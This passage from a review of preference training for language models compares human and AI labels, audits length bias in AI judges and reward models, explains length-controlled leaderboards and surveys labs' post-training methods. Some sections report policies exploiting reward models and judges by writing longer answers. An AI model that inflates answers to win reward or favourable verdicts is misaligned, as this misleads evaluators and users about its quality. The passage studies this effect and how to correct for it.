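| UltraFeedback, one overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
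| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The synthetic datasets average 58.6 and the human ones 55.9. Half of that gap comes from the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which made the model much less safe. Without them the human average is 57.3. The three highest-scoring datasets are all synthetic, but the other three synthetic datasets rank below both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer.

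The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers, size and how the labellers gave their judgments. UltraFeedback's better version averages GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, which alone raises performance by 0.7 points compared with using a single overall score. HelpSteer, whose human labellers also scored separate qualities, did as well as HH-RLHF with about one seventeenth as many pairs.

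Size may matter more than the source of the labels. When Ivison and colleagues cut UltraFeedback to 10,000 prompts and used answers from only strong, only middling or only weak models, its average scores fell to between 57.3 and 58.1. This erased its lead over HelpSteer, the best human dataset of comparable size, which scored 58.0. The smaller subsets also had less variety in answer quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

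UltraFeedback leads HH-RLHF by 2.9 points. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judged some of the benchmarks, which might have favoured the dataset, but this probably isn't the main reason for its lead. UltraFeedback still leads by 2.1 points without the instruction-following category, where the GPT-4 judge had the most influence.

The closest match is between the two AlpacaFarm datasets, one labeled by GPT-4 and the other by humans. Training on GPT-4's labels gave an average score 0.7 points higher, but there were twice as many of them. The difference is also close to the variation between repeated runs, so this pair gives no good evidence that either source is better.

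Djuhera and colleagues also found that UltraFeedback outperformed HelpSteer with newer models, by 51.4 to 50.4 on Llama 3.1 8B and by 58.4 to 57.0 on Qwen 2.5 7B. HelpSteer was again at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its labels. It was small, and an AI judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. An independent reward model's preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in each dataset. By this measure, neither GPT-4's labels nor the human ones were clearly more reliable.

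*AlpacaFarm* tested whether AI labels would lead researchers to the same conclusions about training methods as human labels. It ran one set of experiments with AI labellers and judges, and another with people in both roles. The two rankings of the methods had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when only the models that the researchers had trained themselves were included. Researchers can therefore use AI labels, at \$6 per thousand, in place of human labels to rank methods, although this doesn't show that models trained on AI labels are as good as those trained on human labels.

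### Dividing the work between people and models

If AI labels are cheap and mostly right, people could concentrate on the difficult pairs. Simply combining human and AI labels doesn't seem to help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, chose the pairs for people more carefully. A general-purpose language model first labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs, which reveals where it disagrees with its own training data:

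1. If it scores the labelled winner far above the loser, the AI label is probably right and stays in the data.
2. If it scores the labelled winner far below the loser, the AI label is probably wrong, and the method reverses it without asking anyone.
3. If it finds no strong reason either way, or only mild disagreement, the pair may go to a person.

The corrected labels train a new reward model, and the process repeats. On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues reached about the same label quality as full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data beat models trained on the fully human-labelled data. Copying the human labels perfectly would only have matched their performance, so the gain more likely came from leaving out or correcting doubtful pairs.

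The method depends on the AI labeller being right about the easy pairs. If it consistently misunderstands the task, the reward model will learn the same misunderstanding, and its predictions will not disagree with the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data before the process continues.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of labour at a much larger scale. Fewer than 20 trained annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. An automatic process then curated tens of millions of further pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The largest gains came during the automatic stage, so the human work seems to have helped mainly by making reliable automatic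 selection possible. These results concern the quality of reward models, not of policies trained with them.

### Where AI labels still fall short

Judging summaries of Reddit posts takes no special knowledge, so crowdworkers' labels are a reasonable standard for that task. In medicine or law, agreement with crowdworkers is weak evidence that AI feedback is accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) uses labels from qualified experts as its standard for this reason. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend that human experts remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

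*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found substantial but incomplete agreement between medical experts and an AI grader. Six experts graded 200 answers each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers under the same guidelines. Their agreement was 0.649 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, this corresponds to about 82% agreement.

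The kind of error matters more for training than the exact figure. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important mistakes, while the AI judge relied more on surface similarity to a reference answer and often missed errors of context. A policy trained on the AI judge's ratings could learn to sound like the reference without being medically correct. Preference labelling would probably be even harder, because an AI labeller usually has no reference answer.

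AI labellers may take a side less often than people do on questions of interpretation. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared language models with three human annotators on court opinions and dissents, with "uncertain" as a possible response. Most disagreements seemed to arise because a model chose "uncertain" where a person had picked a side, not because the two picked opposite sides. In preference training, an "uncertain" label would lose information about a pair but wouldn't train the policy on the wrong preference. Every model also agreed with people more often when given the opinion and the dissent together.

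When people disagree about values, there may be no single correct label. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers need to understand disagreement between experts, not just treat it as error, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase real differences between annotators. An AI labeller can match the majority as often as a typical person does and still fail to reflect this variety, as the single GPT-4 prompt did in AlpacaFarm.

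Written principles don't remove the problem, because someone has to choose them. Bai and colleagues describe their 16 principles as fairly ad hoc and say a wider group of people should develop future ones.

The evidence is thinnest for labellers that are weaker than the policy. Lee and colleagues always used a labeller at least as large as the policy, and its agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 73.8% and then 62.7% as they moved to smaller labellers. Bai and colleagues expected AI supervision to keep working only if the supervisor's abilities grow along with those of the model it supervises. The small labeller succeeded on short summaries, which even a weak model can check against the original post. A long proof or a large program would be a much harder test, because a weak labeller might not be able to tell whether the policy's answer is right.

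## Audits of length bias in judges, reward models and trained models

A labeller that can't tell whether an answer is right may go by something easier to see, such as its length. Researchers call this length bias or verbosity bias, and they use the terms for three claims: that AI judges favour long answers, that reward models do, and that much of the improvement measured after RLHF was only added length. The claims have to be tested separately, because a strong judge could be free of the bias while a small reward model trained on noisy comparisons relies almost entirely on length.

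### Why a correlation with length doesn't prove bias

Longer answers often contain more information, so a good judge will often pick them. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 out of 100 pairs. Judge A always picks the better answer. Judge B is far more likely to make a mistake when the shorter answer is better.

| | Picks the longer answer when it is better (70 pairs) | Picks the longer answer when it is worse (30 pairs) | Longer answer wins |
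|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Judge B | 55 | 15 | 70% |

Both judges get the same score in an audit that records only how often the longer answer wins, but their errors differ. Judge B is wrong in 15 of the 70 pairs where the longer answer is better (21%) and in 15 of the 30 pairs where the shorter answer is better (50%). This gap of 29 percentage points is its length bias, and Judge A's gap is zero.

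To measure that gap, an auditor has to know which answer is better. Some researchers pad an answer without adding content, so that the longer version can't be better. Others treat human choices as correct, or make the two answers equally long and see what changes.

### Two tests from 2023

The claim that AI judges favour long answers goes back to a padding test by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Each answer contained a numbered list, which GPT-4 reworded without adding information. They put the reworded copy in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

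Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The strongest judge in the study that people cite for this claim therefore largely passed the test. With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a list is also a crude kind of padding, and a judge that passes this test might still favor an answer padded with a fluent paragraph that adds nothing.

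In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues tested ordinary answers instead. A small open model, Vicuna 7B, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues note that this doesn't establish a bias, because Vicuna's longer answers may have been better.

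They then turned to HH-RLHF, where a human choice was available for each pair, and defined the bias as a difference between two error rates:

$$b = P(\text{judge errs} \mid \text{person chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge errs} \mid \text{person chose the longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. By the same formula, Judge B scores 0.29. The people who labelled HH-RLHF also tended to prefer longer answers, and the formula doesn't penalise a judge for agreeing with them.

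The score assumes that every human label is correct, and HH-RLHF has only one label per pair. If the labellers in the 100-pair example pick the wrong answer a quarter of the time, whatever its length, their labels will on average favour the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. Judge A, which is always right, will disagree with 7.5 of the 60 labels (12.5%) and 17.5 of the 40 (44%). Its score will be 0.31, almost as high as GPT-4's 0.328. The error rate here is invented, but whenever longer answers are usually better, random mistakes in the labels raise the score. GPT-4's score therefore probably overstates its bias.

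### Three audits from 2026

Newer audits seem to contradict each other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that three of five judges favoured longer answers, while a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards shorter ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries and usually chose the longer one.

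| Audit | Material | Measure of bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik (April) | 50 pairs made from a short answer and an expansion with no new facts | Share of pairs won by the longer answer, minus the share won by the shorter | +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o, −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Norman and colleagues (June) | 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench | Correlation between the difference in length and the verdict | Below 0.011 for every judge |
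| Zarei and colleagues (November) | Summaries of 200 news articles by four models | Share of decided pairs won by the longer summary | 74%, falling to 57% at equalised lengths |

Much of the disagreement between the audits must come from their materials and measures rather than from better judges, because some of the same models took part in more than one audit. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 in the June audit but the strongest preference for length in the April one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b were among the judges of the summaries, where the correlation between length and verdict averaged about 0.25, but their correlations in June were 0.010 and 0.002.

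The June figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence about MT-Bench. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluation results, reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate on this benchmark, for both human annotators and GPT-4. The judges in the June audit agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people hadn't marked as ties. If a judge agrees with people 83% of the time and its errors are unrelated to length, it should show about two thirds of the correlation that people show (0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66). A correlation near zero would mean either that people's choices on MT-Bench barely depend on length or that the judges undervalue long answers. Norman and colleagues don't report the human correlation, which would help decide between these explanations.

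The values are also oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move the correlation between two unrelated quantities about 0.02 away from zero, yet none of the 21 judges had a correlation that large in either direction. This may be luck, since all the judges saw the same pairs and their chance errors would be similar. It could also be an artefact of how the results were combined, because each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the sign of the length difference didn't flip with the order, the two halves would cancel and any judge's correlation would be close to zero. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check.

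They caution that they used only one judging prompt and turned off reasoning in several models, and they don't claim that the bias is gone. But they still recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing it, a stronger recommendation than this evidence supports.

Soumik's audit is closer to the original padding test. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178, and an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. With 50 pairs, a score has a standard error of up to 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a borderline case. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, because it could easily be chance and it changed with the prompt. The score rose to +0.06 when Claude had to reason step by step before its verdict, and to +0.14 when Soumik added a scoring rubric and swapped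 the order. Under the same changes, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28.

Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and all five judges are now old models.

Soumik added 25 pairs that each set a full answer against roughly its first 40%. With the basic prompt, the judges chose the full answer 88% to 100% of the time. They evidently don't penalize length when it is useful, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also have scored 100%.

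For the November audit, four open-weight models summarized science articles from the *Guardian*. The winning summaries were on average 13 to 14 words longer than the losing ones. No human compared the summaries, and a longer summary can hold more of the article's facts, so the longer summary's 74% share of wins could reflect bias, better content or both. Zarei and colleagues then had each model rewrite its summaries until they were within 10% of a target length, which was a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Length and the content that comes with it clearly drove most of the original preference. But shortening a summary also removes content, so the drop doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to prefer the longer version.

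Another way to hold quality constant is to look only at pairs that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for models that judge spoken answers, and all of them significantly preferred the longer answer. The bias hardly affected the ranking of the systems, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favor any particular system.

Judges can still be biased when answers are equally long. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare answers to questions about an image. They had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer was more informative. They then measured how much more accurate each judge was when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the other one. On one benchmark, equalising the lengths reduced this gap from 59 points to 45 for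 GPT-4o and from 41 to 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges often chose an answer with a specific but false detail over one that correctly said the image didn't show it, even on questions they answered correctly when asked directly. Like Saito and colleagues' score, the gap is calculated as if human labels were error-free, which probably inflates it. Still, much of what passes for length bias may be a preference for answers that claim more, which a correction for length alone would miss.

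The claim that AI judges favour long answers has held up only in part. Several judges prefer padded text to the same content in fewer words, but others don't, and changing the prompt can create the preference. The original evidence showed the preference clearly only for the two weaker judges.

### Taking length out of a leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2 shows how much a judge's preference for length can distort scores. Its baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% by definition and is also the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

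To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Because every model faces the same baseline, it simplifies to

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\left(a_m + c_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + k_m d_x\right)$$

Here $a_m$ measures the general strength of model $m$, $d_x$ measures how hard question $x$ is for the baseline, and $k_m$ adjusts that difficulty for the model. The middle term contains the lengths of the two answers, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and the standard deviation $s$ of the difference between them. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. The coefficient $c_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the questions to estimate the win rate the model would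 have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose $a_m$ is −0.4, $c_m$ is 0.9, the question term is zero, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, the raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.69)$, or 57%. Without the length term, it falls to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model loses to the baseline.

The next table shows win rates for four models under three instructions.

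| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The correction removes most of the instruction's effect for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but the corrected rate still moves by 12 points for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Even a perfect correction wouldn't necessarily keep the rate constant, because a model that has to be concise may leave out something useful.

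Controlling for length changed the rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose 20 places. Three preference-tuned open models that wrote longer answers than the baseline each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Agreement with human votes also seemed to improve. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for the increase is 0.07, so it could be due to chance. A real improvement would be informative because human voters also like long answers, and removing a shared preference should reduce agreement. The AI judge may have favored length more than the voters did, or the open models' answers may have been long in ways that only the judge rewarded.

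Developers could also try to game the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only some that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on $c_m$, which lowered the prediction to 12.2%.

The regression also can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they explain more, the regression attributes part of the model's credit to length. Norman and colleagues cite this work as the source of their own measure, but theirs is a plain correlation, without the terms for model strength and question difficulty.

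Chatbot Arena's organisers found a preference for length in human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes "style control", which adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_j g_j z_j\right), \qquad z_j \propto \frac{f_j(A) - f_j(B)}{f_j(A) + f_j(B)}$$

The ratings of the two models are $s_A$ and $s_B$. Each $f_j$ is the number of tokens, headers, bold passages or lists in an answer, and $g_j$ is the weight voters give to that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for far more than one between 500 and 520.

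Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a weight above 0.031. If LMSYS scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. The table gives the ranks of four models before and after the corrections.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
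| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor, but for each of these four models, correcting for formatting alone changed the rank at least as much as correcting for length alone. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so the regression has trouble separating their effects. LMSYS also warned that length may correlate with quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question shows its steps, and proposed randomised trials to test this. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

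People themselves favor longer and more formatted answers, so an AI judge meant to predict human votes is biased only if it favors them more strongly than people do. Soumik's results suggest that this happens with formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, two people chose the markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is only a rough guide because one of the two people was Soumik.

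### What reward models learn about length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the same question for reward models in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained models based on Llama 7B on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 dialogue pairs in which a language model wrote one answer after being told to be unhelpful or something similar, so the labels needed no judge.

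Within a batch of answers, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Part of this correlation could be legitimate, since the preferred answers in all three datasets were somewhat longer on average. Singhal and colleagues therefore tried to weaken it and measured how accuracy on held-out pairs changed.

| Reward model | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: correlation | Stack: accuracy | Stack: correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: correlation |
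|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Augmented data | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

In the balanced data, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, which suggests that the standard reward model may have learned little besides length. Balancing also discards pairs, which may explain some of the drop. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so label imbalance can't be the only cause.

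The augmented data, which included artificial comparisons, give the best evidence of a length bias. With these data, the correlation with length fell by a third to a half, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, so the standard reward models had relied on length more than the task required.

The finding that reward models favour long answers has been replicated. Singhal and colleagues found this preference with labels from three sources, Lanchantin and colleagues later found it in a newer reward model for chat, and summaries doubled in length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. How strong the preference is depends on the training data, and the augmented models show that developers can reduce it without losing accuracy.

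### How much of RLHF's gain was length

To find out what this does to a policy, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the standard reward models. They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards only within each group:

$$G = \sum_k w_k\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average reward of the answers in group $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of all answers in that group. $G$ is the gain that remains at equal length, and the rest of the total gain comes from answers shifting into the longer-length groups.

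| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The 98% share for WebGPT is less reliable because PPO more than doubled the length of the answers, so few groups contained answers from both before and after training. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was 85%. The share was lower on Stack, probably because the answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

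These shares describe the reward model's score, and "due to length" includes any content that came with the extra words. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained policies without a learned reward model. The reward depended only on the length of the answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. The simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* judged answers to 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

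| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did as well as a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, within a margin of error of about 4 points. On two datasets, a simple preference for long answers among the judges does not explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 18 more tokens than the SFT model and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text still but won only 48%. On RLCD, longer answers also did worse than those from the length-only policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty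 keeps the policy from reaching the target length through repetition, so it learns to write more descriptively. If so, rewarding length alone also added content.

Some of the extra length was useless, though. Rescaling the rewards during PPO on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons against standard PPO. The results were worse on the other datasets. On RLCD, the same change cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, and the win rate against standard PPO was 41%. A direct penalty on length, which some later training recipes include, worked only on RLCD, where it gave a win rate of 44%. On the other two datasets, the reward failed to improve.

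Today's assistants still write more than they need to. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. The typical number of characters beyond a minimal correct answer differed by a factor of ten or more between models. They didn't compare any model with its version from before preference fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much of the excess comes from that stage.

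The claim that much of RLHF's measured gain came from longer answers holds only in part. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, added length explained much of the gain in reward scores in two of three settings and about half of it in the third. The evidence about actual preferences is thinner, because these were 7-billion-parameter models trained with LoRA and no person judged their answers. People did judge the answers in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where adjusting for length removed more than half of the gain on summaries but very little of it on helpful dialogue.

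## The public record of what laboratories used

Controlled experiments vary the algorithm and hold most other things fixed, usually on models with a few billion parameters. Technical reports on released models show what developers chose when other people were going to use the result. If Meta releases a 405-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, DPO was good enough at a size far beyond the controlled comparisons. That doesn't mean PPO would have done worse, because developers also choose methods that are cheap, familiar or already supported by their software.

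Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their models' weights. Lambert wrote the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* just after the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2 in November 2023. At the time, Lambert knew of no commercial API model trained with DPO and had heard of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic generally didn't share what they had learned. The public record therefore shows only that DPO was popular among open developers.

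The table covers models from OpenAI (InstructGPT), Meta (Llama), Hugging Face (Zephyr), the Allen Institute (Tülu and Olmo), the Swiss Apertus project and Amazon (Rufus-Air). RL stands for reinforcement learning. Meta calls best-of-n cloning "rejection sampling".

| Model | Date of report | Training after SFT | Answers used | Source of labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | PPO | Online | About 40 contractors, through a reward model |
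| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Best-of-n cloning, later followed by PPO | Online, with new comparisons every week | Human annotators and public datasets, through reward models |
| Zephyr 7B | October 2023 | DPO | Offline | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | DPO | Offline | GPT-4 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of best-of-n cloning and DPO | New comparisons in each round | Human annotators |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO, then RL | Online in the RL stage | Automatic checks in the RL stage |
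| Olmo 3 Instruct | December 2025 | DPO, then a version of GRPO | Offline, then online | A rule about model strength and GPT-4.1, then automatic checks |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | RL, then DPO, then a final alignment stage | – | – |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Six RL stages, then RLHF with GRPO | Online | Automatic checks and AI judges, then a public reward model |

### PPO with human labels

OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT 14 months before DPO appeared, so that choice is not evidence against DPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Four ranked answers yield 6 preference pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set could produce about 200,000 pairs or more. PPO then used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no labels.

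The InstructGPT researchers added a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, seven months before Gao and colleagues published curves measuring it. They kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters because this saved a lot of compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. They didn't claim that judging answers needs a smaller network than writing them.

Meta spent far more on labels. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1.4 million human comparisons that Meta collected, plus about 1.5 million from public datasets. Annotations arrived in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' answers to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed.

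Llama 2-Chat went through five successive versions. Up to the fourth, the researchers used only best-of-n cloning, in which the 70-billion-parameter model learned from its own highest-scoring answers and the smaller models learned from the large one's. After that, they also ran PPO, starting from the model that best-of-n cloning had produced. They note that repeated rounds made the two methods more similar, since both kept learning from recent answers. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

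Meta's researchers also tested GPT-4 as a labeller by asking it which of two answers was better. It agreed with Meta's annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's own reward model agreed with them on 63.2%. The test favoured the reward model because it had learned from the same annotators. The reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs they had marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

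"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" concludes that, with everything else equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. The paper offers this as a reason to keep buying labels, not as an experimental result. Later tests with PPO support the claim only for ruling out poor reward models.

### Why open developers took up DPO

The first widely noticed DPO model came from a team with a much smaller budget for labels. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant without human annotation. They used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. DPO appealed to them because it didn't require sampling answers during training. Their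 runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" compares Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, with Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench and Xwin-LM scored 6.19. Their win rates on the original AlpacaEval were 90.6% and 87.8%. This isn't a fair test of the algorithms, because Zephyr started from Mistral 7B and Xwin-LM from Llama 2, and GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's training data and judged the results.

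A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of Zephyr. They chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation" and copied Zephyr's data and settings, including a very low learning rate. According to Lambert, who worked on both models, the first run at that size succeeded. This was good evidence that DPO could be stable at that scale, and it made the method attractive to others who couldn't afford many failed runs.

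The benefits were narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The summary states that DPO improved open-ended answers "without degrading model capabilities". The table shows the change from the SFT model in percentage points. The last column averages seven tests, including the other two shown.

| Model size | AlpacaEval | TydiQA (questions in many languages) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +11.2 | −1.9 | +1.6 |
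| 13B | +10.6 | −13.5 | +0.1 |
| 70B | +8.5 | −17.8 | −1.7 |

The largest model lost a third of its score on the multilingual test, and its average fell. The clear gains were on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was again the judge. Interconnects describes this overlap between labeller and judge as a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. The Tülu 2 team did not train a PPO model for comparison.

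These early successes are also less independent than the number of models suggests. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Lambert lists Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3, and Olmo 2 and 3 as models he helped build with DPO, so several rows in the table may reflect one group's good experience and working code. Lambert also estimates that DPO achieves "~80% or more of the final performance" at far lower cost. The slides give no experiment behind the figure, but it shows that even a leading user of DPO did not choose it as the best method available.

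### Meta switches to DPO

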